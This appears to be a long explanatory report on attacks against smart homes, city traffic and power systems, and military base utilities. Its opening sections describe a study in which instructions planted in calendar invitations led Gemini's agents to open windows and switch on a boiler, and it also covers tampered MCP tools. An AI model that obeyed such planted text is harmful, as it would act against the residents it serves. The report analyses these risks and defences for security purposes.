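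The planted title had no effect until the user asked Gemini about upcoming events. Gemini's calendar agent, a component that can read appointments, then retrieved the planted title along with the real ones. When the user thanked Gemini, its home agent opened the windows. Other invitations caused Gemini to switch on the boiler or the lights.

Google had designed the system so that only a central model, the orchestrator, could start an agent, and each agent's working text stayed private. But the orchestrator had to see the calendar agent's answer to pass it on to the user. That answer included the planted instructions, so they reached the orchestrator, which could then start the home agent.

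Nassi and colleagues assessed 14 threats, only three of which directly affected the home. They inferred the phishing attack and the self-spreading worm from other results instead of demonstrating them, and relied on others' earlier work for disinformation. They also did not report how often the successful attacks would work if repeated.

The researchers rated each threat by combining its impact with its likelihood, a method adapted from the car industry. The table shows some of their ratings, along with their estimates of the risk that would remain after the defences they proposed.

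| Result | Main harm | Rating | Estimate with defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows open | Intrusion into the home | Critical | Medium |
| Boiler switches on | Wasted energy | High | Low |
| Lights switch on | Wasted energy | High | Low |
| Phone starts a video call to the attacker | Spying | Critical | Medium |
| Attacker obtains information from emails | Spying | Critical | Medium |
| Attacker learns the user's location | Spying | High | Low |
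| Calendar event disappears | Disruption | Medium | Very low |

The researchers report that 73% of the threats were high risk or worse, although their own list puts 10 of the 14, or 71%, in those categories. They rated the open windows "critical" because someone could photograph the resident through them. They rated the safety impact, the chance of a burglar climbing in, one step lower, as "severe".

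Likelihood was the average of six scores, each from 0 for difficult to 3 for easy. They covered the equipment, expertise, opportunity, knowledge and preparation time that an attack needed, and how much the victim had to do. By the paper's definitions, the window attack scores

$$\frac{3 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 2}{6} = 2.5$$

and anything from 2.4 upwards counts as "very likely". The label is misleading, because the scores measure how easy an attack is, not how often anyone attempts it. A burglar may still find it easier to break the window.

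### Google's response

The researchers reported their findings to Google on 22 February 2025 and agreed to give it 90 days to respond. Google said it had added confirmations for sensitive actions, including device control, tightened its handling of web links, and added software that filters out planted instructions. It reran the original attacks and many variations in internal tests, and said the defences had held. Google called the attacks "theoretical" in its statement, although videos show them opening windows.

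The lower ratings in the table do not come from repeating the attacks. Nassi and colleagues estimated how much harder an attack would become if an assistant had five defences, which only partly match those Google described. One, for example, compares what the assistant would do with and without the outside text, and asks the user if the two differ. With all the relevant defences in place, the likelihood score falls to

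$$\frac{1 + 1 + 3 + 0 + 0 + 2}{6} \approx 1.17$$

which is just below the 1.2 at which "unlikely" becomes "moderately likely". If any one factor turned out to be a single point easier, the score would be 1.33, and the threats with a critical impact would go back from medium to high risk. The direction of the change is plausible, but the exact ratings depend on guesses about an attacker who has not yet tried.

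### False sensor data and tampered tools

Planted text is only one way to mislead an assistant. The survey *Securing AI Agents in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Hatami, Pham and colleagues, 2026) also covers false sensor signals and tampered tools. Tools are outside services that an assistant can use, and many assistants connect to them through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for exchanging data and requests.

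Suppose an assistant plans the heating using a thermometer and a weather service. A false thermometer reading would affect the assistant just as it would affect a thermostat. A weather service that someone has tampered with could falsely forecast a warm night, causing the assistant to leave the heating off. It could also return text that the assistant takes as an instruction to do something unrelated to the weather. Checking whether the forecast is plausible could catch the false forecast but might miss the instruction.

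Hatami and colleagues consider planted instructions more likely than sensor attacks because planting instructions takes less skill, but they think sensor attacks could have a greater impact. They also warn that generative AI can produce new sensor data that follows the expected physical patterns, so an attacker would not have to replay an old recording. Small devices in a home often lack the computing power to compare several sensors thoroughly.

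### Tests since the Gemini study

An assistant can also go wrong when nobody is attacking it, because homes are full of speech and text meant for somebody else. In *PromptShield Home*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) acted out scenes in a home with a television, cameras and a smart speaker. In some scenes, a television programme or a conversation contained words that sounded like a command. In others, a resident gave a real command or fell. The correct response was to act in three of the 17 video clips and to do nothing or ask in the other 14.

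The researchers compared AI models with simple detectors that respond to a keyword or a body position. The detectors acted in all 17 clips, including one in which a yoga pose looked like a fall. Most of the AI models acted in no more than one of the 14 clips that called for no action, but they ignored nearly every real command, and every model missed the real fall. One model did worse when given a written transcript of the sound, taking four wrong actions, because the transcripts contained errors.

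A system that never did anything would have been right in 14 of the 17 clips, or 82%, so a useless assistant can still get a high overall score. The results are also a rough guide at best, because the researchers worked out how typical detectors would respond instead of running real ones, and they tested fairly small models that may not represent the best assistants of late 2026. They suggest letting a motion sensor or radar detect a possible fall and using an AI model only to rule out false alarms.

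*When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) studies robots in a simulated home rather than fixed appliances. It measures whether robots controlled by language models carry out planted instructions and abandon their proper tasks. The simulator does not model fires or injuries, so any physical harm must be inferred from what the robots did.

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a criminal using planted text to operate devices in somebody's home. Hatami and colleagues mention incidents in which attackers hijacked AI assistants at companies, and say these show how someone might gain control of machinery such as robotic arms. But they do not name the companies or give dates, so their account is weak evidence that such attacks have caused physical harm.

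### Thousands of robot vacuums on one cloud service

Each of the attacks so far affects one home at a time, but a flaw in a manufacturer's cloud service can expose every home that uses it. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums* that in February 2026 the software engineer Sammy Azdoufal wanted to steer his new DJI Romo robot vacuum with a games controller. He used an AI coding assistant to work out how the vacuum's app communicated with DJI's servers, then wrote his own program to do the same.

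About 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries responded, according to DroneXL (2026). Azdoufal could see through their cameras, listen through their microphones and look at floor plans of strangers' homes. He did this without stealing a password, because DJI's service checked that he was a genuine customer but did not check which vacuum was his.

The documented harm was a loss of privacy, and most of it was potential. According to TechSpot, DJI said that very few users had exploited the flaw and that nearly all of them were security researchers. DJI also said it had already been working on a fix, which had not yet reached every machine. It fixed the flaw soon after Azdoufal's warning, but he then found other weaknesses, one so serious that the technology site The Verge withheld the details.

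The flaw also allowed remote control of the vacuums, according to OECD's *Security Flaw in DJI ROMO Robot Vacuums Exposes Thousands to Privacy Breach* (2026), an AI-generated summary. A small vacuum cannot do much damage by itself, but in the flat with the three rules, anyone who drove it past the hallway sensor could unlock the front door. Nobody has reported such a case among Romo owners. Someone who controlled thousands of more powerful appliances could also strain the power grid by switching them on at the same time.

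### Confirmations and permissions

The most direct protection is for the assistant to ask the resident before doing anything risky. Fernandes and colleagues point out that opposite commands to the same device can carry very different risks. Switching an oven off by mistake spoils dinner, while switching it on may start a fire. An assistant could therefore turn an oven off or lock a door without asking, but need approval to turn the oven on or unlock the door.

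A confirmation works only if it describes the real action. Nest required apps to ask before changing certain settings but did not check the wording, so an app could get consent with a misleading explanation. An assistant misled by planted text may also describe the action wrongly. It is safer for the lock or hub to write a question such as "Unlock the front door?" from the actual command and send it to the resident's phone.

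A spoken "yes" is weaker evidence of consent. It could come from the television or a laser aimed at the microphone, and Hatami and colleagues cite software that can copy a voice from three seconds of recording.

If an assistant asked too many questions, people would learn to approve requests without reading them. One model in the tests by Zhang and colleagues asked the user in all 17 clips under one set of instructions, which was safe but unhelpful. In an emergency, a person who has fallen may be unable to answer, so an alarm could call for help if nobody replies within a minute.

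Limiting permissions reduces the number of actions that need a confirmation. An assistant that reads email does not need to control the locks, and an app that monitors batteries needs only the battery level. In an article for The Conversation, Fernandes was comfortable giving remote access to window shades and desk lamps but wary of relying on remotely controlled locks, fire alarms and ovens. Limiting permissions also makes an assistant less convenient, since many people buy one so that a single request can control everything.

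### Physical limits in the home

Some safety limits work regardless of what the assistant or cloud service does. A boiler's overheating cut-out keeps a false "on" command from becoming dangerous, so the likely result is a higher energy bill. A window restrictor stops the window from opening wide enough for a person to climb through. Some ovens will not start remotely unless someone has first pressed a button on the oven.

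Cold requires a different safeguard, a separate frost thermostat wired directly to the boiler, which can start the heating when the house gets close to freezing. This could stop the pipes from bursting, though it would not keep the rooms comfortable.

The front door is a harder case because residents want it to keep strangers out but also let people escape. If the lock always opens by hand from the inside, people can escape without any automation. Automatically unlocking the door when smoke is detected then mainly helps firefighters, and a resident may decide that this is not worth the risk of a false alarm unlocking the door.

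Physical limits can protect privacy too. A shutter over a camera blocks the view even if the manufacturer's service gives a stranger access, although the microphone may still work.

### Laws and labels for home devices

Britain has had binding security rules for connected consumer products since April 2024. They ban easily guessed default passwords and require manufacturers to provide a contact for reporting flaws and to state how long they will supply security updates. Similar rules took effect in Australia in March 2026. Both countries' rules address a common weakness, but better passwords would not have protected the Romo owners, because Azdoufal logged in with his own valid credentials.

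European Union rules cover more of the problem. Since August 2025, most internet-connected wireless devices sold there have had to protect networks and personal data. Since September 2026, a broader law, the Cyber Resilience Act, has required manufacturers to report weaknesses that attackers are exploiting, with a first warning due within 24 hours. Its main security requirements take effect in December 2027. They will also cover cloud services that a product needs in order to work, and smart locks, security cameras and home assistants will face stricter assessment rules than most other products.

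The United States relies on a voluntary label, the Cyber Trust Mark, which its communications regulator approved in 2024. UL Solutions, the company chosen to run the scheme, withdrew in December 2025.

None of these schemes appears to test specifically whether an assistant will obey instructions hidden in a calendar invitation. They also apply mainly to individual products. In the worked example, the smoke alarm, the hub and the lock could each meet every requirement and the door could still unlock, because the resident wrote the rule that connects them.

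## Traffic, power and warning systems in smart cities

In a city, thousands of cheap sensors feed shared software that divides green lights or electricity among everyone. One false input can therefore delay people or cut off their power even if they own no connected device, whereas a false smoke alarm that opens a front door puts the lock's owner at risk.

### How a traffic signal turns arrivals into green time

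The simplest traffic signals follow a timetable. Adaptive signals adjust their timing to the traffic, which they usually measure with cameras or wire loops under the road. The Intelligent Traffic Signal System (I-SIG), sponsored by the US Department of Transportation, gets its data from connected cars, which broadcast their position and speed. Software at the junction then estimates when each one will reach the stop line.

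The software then looks for the sequence of greens with the least total delay:

$$D = \sum_i \left(t_i^{\text{leave}} - t_i^{\text{arrive}}\right)$$

Here $t_i^{\text{arrive}}$ is the time when car $i$ should reach the junction and $t_i^{\text{leave}}$ is the time when it can drive on. Suppose ten cars are waiting on a side road, and one more car will reach the main road's green light in 20 seconds. Holding the green for that car would delay the other ten by 20 seconds each, or 200 seconds in total. If the late car would otherwise wait 40 seconds for the next green, the software should let the side road go first.

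I-SIG reduced total delay by 26.6% in tests at real junctions in Arizona and California. *Exposing Congestion Attack on Emerging Connected Vehicle based Traffic Signal Control*, a 2018 paper by Chen, Yin and colleagues, examined whether one car sending false data could undo that benefit.

### One false car in a traffic simulation

A car parked near the junction, for example in a petrol station, could report a false position and speed. Its messages still carried a valid digital signature because they came from a registered vehicle.

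Chen and colleagues used simulated traffic because an attack on a real junction would have been unethical. They ran a typical American junction with medium traffic for three simulated hours and saved the 873 moments at which I-SIG had to plan its next greens. For each moment, they tried every possible false arrival and kept the most harmful one. With I-SIG's standard settings, a single false car increased the delay in 99.9% of cases, by an average of 68.1%. Combined with the 26.6% saving, that gives

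$$(1 - 0.266) \times (1 + 0.681) \approx 1.23$$

or about 23% more delay than at a junction without I-SIG. The comparison is rough because the saving comes from road tests and the increase from a simulation.

One car among more than 100 had such a large effect because the developers took a shortcut. The roadside computer had only a few seconds to make each plan, so they limited how far ahead it could plan. Within that limit, each stream of traffic got only one green light, and the software gave priority to plans that served every car. It therefore held the green for the late car, however long the ten cars on the side road had to wait.

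A longer planning horizon solved most of this problem when every car was connected. In a second simulation, based on an hour of traffic the researchers had filmed at a real junction, the added delay fell from 66.7% to 4.8%.

But if many cars are not connected, I-SIG has to estimate their positions. When a connected car reports that it has stopped 130 metres from the stop line, the software estimates that a queue of about 20 cars fills the gap. When a quarter to three-quarters of cars were connected, false queues increased total delay by 133 to 193%, even with the longer horizon. Cars waiting to turn left overflowed their lane and blocked the traffic behind them. On one road into the junction, about 22% of the drivers who arrived during the jam needed more than seven minutes for a trip that normally took half a minute.

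The simulated attacker knew which planning method the junction used. Huang, Wong and colleagues (2020), in *Impact Evaluation of Falsified Data Attacks*, studied a more realistic attacker who cannot see the control logic and has to build an approximate model of it. Knowing the control logic matters because a badly chosen false report can improve traffic flow.

Few American drivers face this risk today. The US government had planned to require the necessary radios in new cars, but it withdrew the proposal in 2023.

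### Tampering with real traffic signals

Ordinary networked traffic signals have had simpler weaknesses. Ghena, Beyer and colleagues (2014) tested a working system of nearly 100 junctions for *Green Lights Forever*, with the cooperation of a road agency in Michigan. The system's radio links had no encryption, and its equipment still used default passwords. The researchers gained control of it and could change the lights on command.

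They could not give green to two conflicting streams of traffic because each junction had a malfunction management unit, a safety interlock that checks the combination of lights. If every light turned green, for instance, the unit could switch them all to flashing red, as MIT Technology Review explained. This prevents the most dangerous outcome but slows traffic, and a technician has to visit the junction to reset it. An attacker could therefore trigger the units faster than technicians could reach them.

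The false car in the I-SIG simulation would not trigger the unit, because it only extends a permitted green light. But I-SIG's hardware enforces a maximum green time, which limits the delay the car can cause in each cycle.

In 2006, during a labour dispute, two Los Angeles traffic engineers sabotaged the traffic lights at four busy junctions. Gordon, writing for the traffic industry's Intertraffic, reports that they caused days of congestion but no accidents. Both engineers received two years' probation in 2009. They used access they had through their jobs, so the case is weak evidence of how easily an outsider could do the same.

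### Switching many appliances at once

Electricity supply has to match demand from second to second. The generators on a grid turn in step, and their speed sets its frequency, 60 Hz in North America and 50 Hz in most other places. If demand suddenly exceeds supply, the generators slow down and the frequency drops. The initial rate is

$$\frac{df}{dt} = -\frac{f_0}{2} \cdot \frac{\Delta P}{K}$$

where $f_0$ is the normal frequency, $\Delta P$ is the shortfall in power and $K$ is the energy stored in the spinning machines. Suppose a small 50 Hz grid stores 10,000 megawatt-seconds and is suddenly short of 300 megawatts. Its frequency starts to fall by 0.75 Hz per second. With half as many machines spinning, it would fall twice as fast.

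A sudden rise in demand can also overload a transmission line. If a protective relay then disconnects the line, the power it carried shifts to other lines and may overload them too, starting a cascading failure.

*BlackIoT* (Soltan, Mittal and Poor, 2018) simulated an attacker switching on thousands of internet-connected air conditioners and water heaters at once. On a small model of the western American grid, a 30% rise in demand disconnected every generator. Causing that rise would take about 90,000 air conditioners in the area the model covered. On a model of Poland's grid at its summer peak in 2008, a rise of only 1%, equivalent to 210,000 air conditioners, caused 263 line failures and cut off 86% of demand.

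A year later, *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy* (Huang, Cardenas and Baldick, 2019) repeated the test on a model of a real North American grid with more than 5,000 connection points. It included the protections that grids already have, and got much milder results.

| Sudden change in demand | Air conditioners needed | Simulated result |
|---|---|---|
| 1% rise | About 822,000 | Frequency dips from 60 to 59.875 Hz; nobody loses power |
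| 10% rise | More than 8 million | Automatic cuts to 5% of demand stop the fall in frequency |
| 30% rise | About 24 million | Cuts reach 25% of demand, and parts of the grid settle at different frequencies |
| 30% fall | About 24 million | A quarter of generation disconnects, and the frequency returns to nearly 60 Hz |

The two studies treated overloaded lines differently. Soltan and colleagues removed a line as soon as it exceeded its rating, but a real relay lets a slightly overloaded line run for a while. The Polish result also conflicts with a basic rule of grid operation, that a grid must survive the loss of any single component. Texas, for example, keeps at least 2,700 megawatts in reserve in case two nuclear units fail together. A 1% rise in its peak demand would have been about 700 megawatts. Huang and colleagues argue that if a 1% rise in demand could bring down the Polish model,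 the model did not represent a properly run grid.

Their criticism is convincing for an attack spread evenly across a grid. However, they assumed that every protection was set correctly, which was not true in some past blackouts. They also left open what would happen if the attacker concentrated on one area.

In *MaDIoT 2.0*, Shekari, Cardenas and Beyah (2022) tested that case on a standard model of the New England grid. Evenly spread attacks caused a blackout in no more than about 4% of simulations, even with 500,000 devices. Attacks on three neighbouring weak points succeeded far more often, because distant generators could not deliver enough power to the affected area. Automatic cuts to demand across the whole grid did not correct this local shortage.

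Only five or six of the 9,139 possible combinations of three points worked well, and the best choice changed with the state of the grid. The attacker would need up-to-date information about the grid and enough hacked appliances in the right places. *Analysis of IoT-Based Load Altering Attacks Against Power Grids* (2020) describes another demanding attack, in which the attacker monitors the grid's frequency and keeps adjusting the appliances in response.

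### Solar panels under remote control

A solar inverter converts the direct current from solar panels into the alternating current the grid uses. An attacker who controls inverters can change the supply of power instead of demand. Many inverters can also raise or lower the local voltage, which a hacked water heater cannot do directly. They do this with reactive power, which flows back and forth without delivering net energy.

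In *Destabilizing Power Grid and Energy Market by Cyberattacks on Smart Inverters*, Hui, Karumba and colleagues (2025) used a year of market data from one Australian state to find out when its grid would be most vulnerable. At midday, rooftop solar sometimes met about 75% of demand. Few conventional generators were spinning at those times, so the grid's frequency could change quickly. The reserves to replace lost power could be as low as 10 to 15% of solar output, because planners had sized them for the failure of a power station.

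On 16 March 2021, a cloudbank crossing Western Australia cut rooftop solar output by about 300 megawatts within a few minutes, much as an attack on solar inverters might. Grid frequency fell to 49.5 Hz, well above the 48.75 Hz at which automatic power cuts begin. An attacker could switch off inverters faster than a cloud can cover solar panels, but Hui and colleagues conclude that an attack would have a significant effect only with careful planning.

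*Grid Trouble in Paradise* (Raymaker, Asiamah and colleagues, 2026) found 66,379 solar devices in more than 150 countries that attackers could reach over the internet. At least 11,826 appeared to have known security flaws, judging by their software versions, but the researchers did not try to break into them.

They then used a model of the grid on the Hawaiian island of Oahu to calculate the most harm an attacker could do through the island's exposed inverters. These had a combined capacity of 41.1 megawatts, less than 4% of the island's peak demand. An attacker controlling all of them could push the voltage below 80% of normal at any one of 18 connection points (out of 37), and could overload any one of six lines (out of 89). Low voltage can overheat motors, and operators may have to disconnect an overloaded line.

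These results are upper limits. Each comes from a separate attack designed for one point or line, so the 18 voltage drops would not all happen together. The calculation also assumes perfect coordination and does not model the second-by-second action of protective relays, which made a large difference in the appliance studies. If the attacker controlled less than 40% of the exposed capacity, the voltage stayed above its lower limit everywhere.

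### Attacks on real power systems

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of attackers destabilising a grid with household appliances. The best-known attacks on grids targeted the control systems. On 23 December 2015, intruders disconnected substations at three Ukrainian electricity companies, leaving about 225,000 customers without power. A second attack cut power to part of Kyiv for more than an hour in December 2016.

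Attackers have begun to target smaller generators as well. In December 2025, they used exposed equipment to disrupt systems at wind and solar farms across Poland. The country's computer emergency team reported that the farms lost communication with the grid operator but kept producing electricity. Raymaker and colleagues cite an estimate that a broader attack could have removed more than a gigawatt of supply.

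Some attackers take over solar equipment to make money and have no interest in the grid. *Admittance-Guided Inverter Dispatch Command Manipulation Attack* (2026) mentions that in 2024 attackers hijacked Contec solar devices and used them for financial fraud.

### False sirens and talking crosswalks

A false public signal can cause trouble without controlling any machinery, because people act on it. Starting late on 7 April 2017, all 156 emergency sirens in Dallas, Texas, sounded on and off for more than an hour and a half, though there was no emergency. Residents made about 4,400 calls to 911, and some callers waited up to six minutes for an answer.

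Dallas officials said that somebody had triggered the city's sirens by radio, without breaking into a computer. The attacker needed only a transmitter within range and the right signal, because the sirens did not check who had sent it. Some security specialists suspected that the attacker had recorded the signal during a routine test and replayed it, but the city did not publish the details. Staff had to shut down the whole system to stop the noise, and Dallas was temporarily without sirens during the spring storm season. The city later added encryption.

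In April 2025, pedestrians who pressed crosswalk buttons in Palo Alto, Menlo Park and Redwood City, California, heard what seemed to be AI-generated imitations of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. Crosswalks in Seattle soon played similar messages imitating Jeff Bezos. The pranksters had replaced the buttons' recorded messages over a short-range wireless link, and security specialists pointed to default passwords that nobody had changed.

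The traffic lights kept working, so most pedestrians could ignore the joke messages. Blind pedestrians could not ignore them as easily, because they use the spoken messages to know when they may cross. Palo Alto switched off the spoken messages while it dealt with the problem, which also removed the crossing information.

### From a power cut to a hospital without water

City services depend on one another, so a failure in one can affect places that are protected against the original fault. The Texas winter storm of February 2021 is a well-documented example, although it involved no attack.

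Early on 15 February, frozen equipment and fuel shortages shut down power stations just as demand for heating rose. The grid's frequency stayed below 59.4 Hz for 4 minutes and 23 seconds. If it had stayed there for nine minutes, more generators would have disconnected automatically, and the whole grid might have collapsed. Operators prevented this by ordering power cuts that eventually reached 20,000 megawatts. More than 4.5 million homes and businesses lost electricity, many of them for days.

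Some of the power cuts made the shortage worse. They shut down gas wells and processing plants whose owners had not registered them as critical, which left power stations with less fuel.

In Austin, burst pipes and taps left dripping to prevent freezing were already draining the water system. On 17 February, the city's largest water treatment plant also lost power for several hours. Pressure fell, and the city told everyone to boil their water.

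That day, St. David's South Austin Medical Center lost water pressure. Its heating boiler needed water, so the building began to lose heat. Staff used bottled water for washing, and the hospital arranged to move some patients elsewhere. Operators try to spare hospitals from power cuts, but that did not protect this one from a water shortage.

The same storm shows why even the milder appliance simulations are a concern. Automatic power cuts can save a grid from collapse but may still seriously harm the people and services they cut off.

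An attack on a waterworks could start such a chain partway through, while the power is still on. After the water attacks of July 2026, *Attacks on water systems could disrupt services for consumers* (Miller, 2026) included first responders among those at risk. Emergency call centres are also vulnerable. In August 2026, malware hit the 911 systems of Suisun City, California, which has about 30,000 people, and the city declared an emergency, according to TechSpot's *A California city just declared an emergency* (2026).

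### How much control cities have given to AI

"Smart city" often means networked equipment that follows ordinary rules. *Smart Highways Need Stronger Protection* (gHale, 2026) describes how Georgia's traffic centre uses sensors, cameras and programmable logic controllers (PLCs) to warn drivers, operate roadside devices and help staff respond to problems. Researchers at Georgia Tech began working with the state in December 2025 to secure the network.

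Adaptive traffic signals are older than the current wave of AI. Sydney developed its system in the 1970s, and I-SIG uses conventional optimisation, not a model trained on data. Some newer systems give AI direct control of the signals. Surtrac, which plans each junction's green lights in real time, started at nine junctions in Pittsburgh in 2012 and later spread to about 50. In Hangzhou, China, Alibaba's City Brain has adjusted signals across much of the city.

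Other projects leave the final decision to people. Google's Green Light analyses traffic and recommends new signal timings, which city engineers can accept or reject. In 2023, Google said Green Light was running at 70 junctions in 12 cities. No complete count of AI-controlled signals appears to exist for 2026, and these examples are too few and too different to support an estimate.

Power grid operators use machine learning mainly to forecast demand and wind and solar output. The relays and automatic power cuts that act within seconds generally follow fixed thresholds. A false forecast could leave a grid short of reserves, but operators would have some time to notice that it did not match actual demand.

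## Military bases and the utilities they depend on

A large military base resembles a small city. People live, work and shop there, and it needs power, water, cooling and fuel for homes, aircraft and radars. The US Army's bases alone had about a billion square feet of building space, 323 utility systems and 267 fire stations, according to *The Internet of Things (IOT)* (2019), a study by the Army Science Board, the Army's independent advisers.

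A base also has guarded gates, a watched perimeter and, increasingly, unmanned vehicles. Its heating and water systems often use the same commercial controllers as civilian buildings, so the same attacks can work on them. The consequences may be more serious, because overheating that might close a shopping centre for the day could force a command post to interrupt an operation.

### What a smart base was meant to do

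The Army Science Board wanted the Army to copy what cities and companies were doing with networked sensors. The sensors would help switch off heating and lights in empty buildings, give warning when a lift or chiller was about to fail, and even track soldiers' sleep and fitness. The board expected the Army to spend about $700 million on electricity in 2019, 70% of it in small and medium-sized buildings, and estimated that automation could save 20% of that:

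$$700 \times 0.7 \times 0.2 \approx 98 \text{ million dollars a year}$$

The 20% figure came from a case study of one refitted building, and the calculation left out the cost of defending the new devices against attackers. The board recommended spending $50 million a year on pilot projects before any wider rollout.

The board also warned that an attacker could distort sensor data or send counterfeit control messages, which might start a fire or make a building too hot or cold to use at a crucial time. Even accurate data could help an enemy, because a sensor that detects empty rooms also reveals which headquarters has people working late. The board suggested encrypting and signing all sensor data and control messages, which would stop many forgeries but would not keep an attacker from spoofing a sensor itself. The board found no Army office that took responsibility for the overall design of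 such networks or for their data.

The U.S. Army's *Army Installations Strategy* (2020) set a 2035 target for modernising Army bases. Sensors would feed a shared display of conditions at each base and across the Army, and machine learning would help staff act on problems early. The planners expected enemies to attack bases inside the United States, including with cyberattacks. They also assumed that the Army would become unable to buy infrastructure without a network connection.

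The strategy would let the Army quickly move work from one base to another as local conditions changed. A false reading at one base could then affect decisions about others. For example, commanders might divert aircraft from a working airfield because the shared display wrongly showed a power outage there.

Early smart-base projects were modest. Breaking Defense's *Army Seeks Security For ‘Smart’ Base Networks* (2021) describes a pilot console that gave base commanders existing data on everything from mould to water treatment. Fort Carson in Colorado planned to run two self-driving shuttles. Andrew Nelson, an Army research official, warned that smart-city technology would expose bases to new threats.

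### Invented scenarios and known weaknesses

In 2017 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, examined how the Pentagon dealt with connected devices. Its report, *Internet of Things*, includes four hypothetical scenarios that defence officials devised to show what could go wrong.

In one scenario, an attacker breaks into a smart electricity meter and from there disrupts an industrial control system, which interferes with a military mission. Suppose the system cools a room full of servers. Computers turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so without cooling the air would warm at a rate of

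$$\frac{dT}{dt} = \frac{P}{C}$$

where $P$ is the heat the servers give off and $C$ is the energy needed to warm the air by one degree. With 100 kilowatts of servers and 500 cubic metres of air, $C$ is about 600 kilojoules per degree, and the temperature would rise by about 10 degrees a minute. The walls and equipment would absorb some of the heat and slow the rise, but the servers might still shut down before a technician could restore the cooling.

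In another scenario, an insider exploits poor password management to take over a dry dock's water controls, then floods the dock and damages the ship inside. The other two involve a smart television that collects intelligence and an attacker who eavesdrops through a senior official's car or takes control of it.

In 2015, according to GAO, assessors at an Army facility found that an attacker could get into its industrial control systems through wireless devices, and that the effects could spread and disrupt the facility's mission. GAO did not name the facility.

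Pentagon policy did not adequately cover smart televisions in unsecured areas or the apps that run on connected devices, and its main policies on cybersecurity and physical security did not mention such devices. No policy directed the armed services to apply existing security procedures to industrial control systems. This was probably the most dangerous gap, because those systems control power and water.

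GAO recommended better risk assessments and a review of policy, and considered both recommendations implemented as of May 2022. By then, the Pentagon had collected risk assessments from its components and issued more guidance, but that does not prove that individual bases had secured their devices.

### Freezer failures at base stores

In late August 2026, freezers malfunctioned at at least six commissaries, the grocery stores on US bases. *Pentagon Cyber Command Freezer Probe Explained* (Parry, 2026) reports that freezers at Fort Huachuca in Arizona went into defrost mode overnight and heated the food inside. Attackers used defrost mode, a normal freezer function, against French supermarkets in October.

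The Pentagon is treating the freezer failures as a suspected hack, according to a 29 October report, *Pentagon treating military base freezer malfunctions as suspected cyberattack, officials say* (Satter, Vicens and Stewart, 2026). A unit of US Cyber Command is helping to investigate, and Army investigators are working with the French police. Officials suspect Iran, according to *Officials suspect Iran of cyberattacks on military base freezers* (DiMolfetta, 2026). On 5 November, US agencies warned that hackers were targeting temperature controls around the world, according to *US agencies warn of refrigeration hacks amid suspected attacks on military bases* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

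The public evidence is still limited. When Parry wrote, officials had not disclosed how anyone had gained access or what commands they had sent. Several failures within a few days suggest a common cause, but a faulty software update or a contractor's mistake could also affect several stores at once. The report of freezers defrosting comes from one base, while other bases mentioned only refrigeration problems. The known harm was spoiled food and restricted sales. Fort Irwin in California placed emergency orders and expected to restock within 48 hours.

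### Electronic checks at the gate

Many bases check visitors electronically. A scanner reads a person's card, software checks it against government databases, and a guard decides whether to let the person in. A forged card could pass this check, and an altered record might let a banned person enter with a genuine card.

GAO's *DOD Installations* (2019) found that the Air Force and the Defense Logistics Agency knew how much their bases used these systems, but the Army, Navy and Marine Corps did not monitor their use. As a result, the extent of use was unknown at more than 100 installations, according to Roll Call's *US military bases lack digital security oversight, audit finds*. The Pentagon withheld an earlier, fuller version of the audit from the public for security reasons.

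The public audit reports no hacked gates. But a service that does not know whether its guards are scanning cards is also unlikely to notice that a scanner has been producing wrong results.

GAO has closed three of its five recommendations. The one addressed to the Army remains open, although the Army has begun counting card scans at 98 bases. The Pentagon has only partly carried out another, on measuring how quickly it fixes technical faults.

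### Power and water from outside the fence

Most bases buy their electricity from civilian companies. GAO reported in 2009 that 31 of the Pentagon's 34 most critical assets relied mainly on commercial power grids. In its 2020 strategy, the Army describes the power, water and communications systems on bases and in surrounding communities as a "weak link" in its readiness. An attacker can therefore disrupt a base without touching the base's own network. The intruders who altered PLC programs in 2026, for example, reached local water and energy systems.

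Army policy requires bases to be able to supply their critical missions with power and water for at least 14 days without outside help. A separate law says that by the end of the 2030 fiscal year, power for critical missions on all US bases must be available 99.9% of the time. That allows an outage of

$$0.001 \times 8{,}760 \approx 8.8 \text{ hours a year}$$

Backup power also depends on accurate fuel readings. Suppose a base's generators burn 1,000 litres a day, and the gauge shows 14,000 litres when the tank holds only 6,000. The base would appear to meet the 14-day requirement, but its generators would stop after six days.

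The best way to find such problems is a "black start" exercise, in which a base disconnects from the grid and runs on its own generators. Fort Bragg in North Carolina held one without warning in April 2019 to rehearse its response to a cyberattack. It lasted about 12 hours, and the base later apologised to residents. An exercise like this can reveal a generator that will not start, even if the operator display shows it as ready. But it would not reveal the false fuel gauge, because 6,000 litres is more than enough for 12 hours. There appears to be no public count of bases that have shown they can last 14 days.

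A suspicious reading can disrupt a base even when its water is safe. On 14 August 2024 the German armed forces sealed off their base at Cologne-Wahn after they found a hole in a fence near its waterworks and unusual values in its tap water. They told people not to drink the water, but further tests found no contamination. Nobody has publicly reported that anyone tampered with the measurements, but an attacker who could falsify such readings might cause the same disruption without contaminating the water.

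### Chinese access to infrastructure on Guam and elsewhere

Guam is an American island in the western Pacific with large air and naval bases, which would be important in a war over Taiwan. In May 2023, Microsoft reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls Volt Typhoon had broken into infrastructure organisations on Guam and elsewhere in the United States. Microsoft had "moderate confidence" that the group was preparing to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis.

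In February 2024 CISA, the National Security Agency, the FBI and other agencies said they had confirmed intrusions at communications, energy, transport and water organisations, including some on Guam. The intruders had kept access to some victims' systems for at least five years. They often used stolen passwords and the victims' own software, which made their activity hard to distinguish from normal work.

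The agencies had high confidence that the group was positioning itself to reach operational technology. They thought its choice of targets did not fit ordinary spying. At one water utility, the intruders spent nine months moving through the office network and gained potential access to treatment plants, wells and an electrical substation. The agencies warned that the group could tamper with server-room cooling, as in the smart-meter example, or disrupt energy and water controls.

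The public evidence that the group had access to these networks is fairly strong, but the evidence of what it intended to do is weaker. The agencies did not report that the group had altered a reading or sent a harmful command. They also did not name most of the victims, so outsiders cannot work out which bases those organisations serve. Part of the case for a threat to bases comes from unnamed American officials, who told the *New York Times* in July 2023 that the intrusions could let China cut off power, water and communications to bases.

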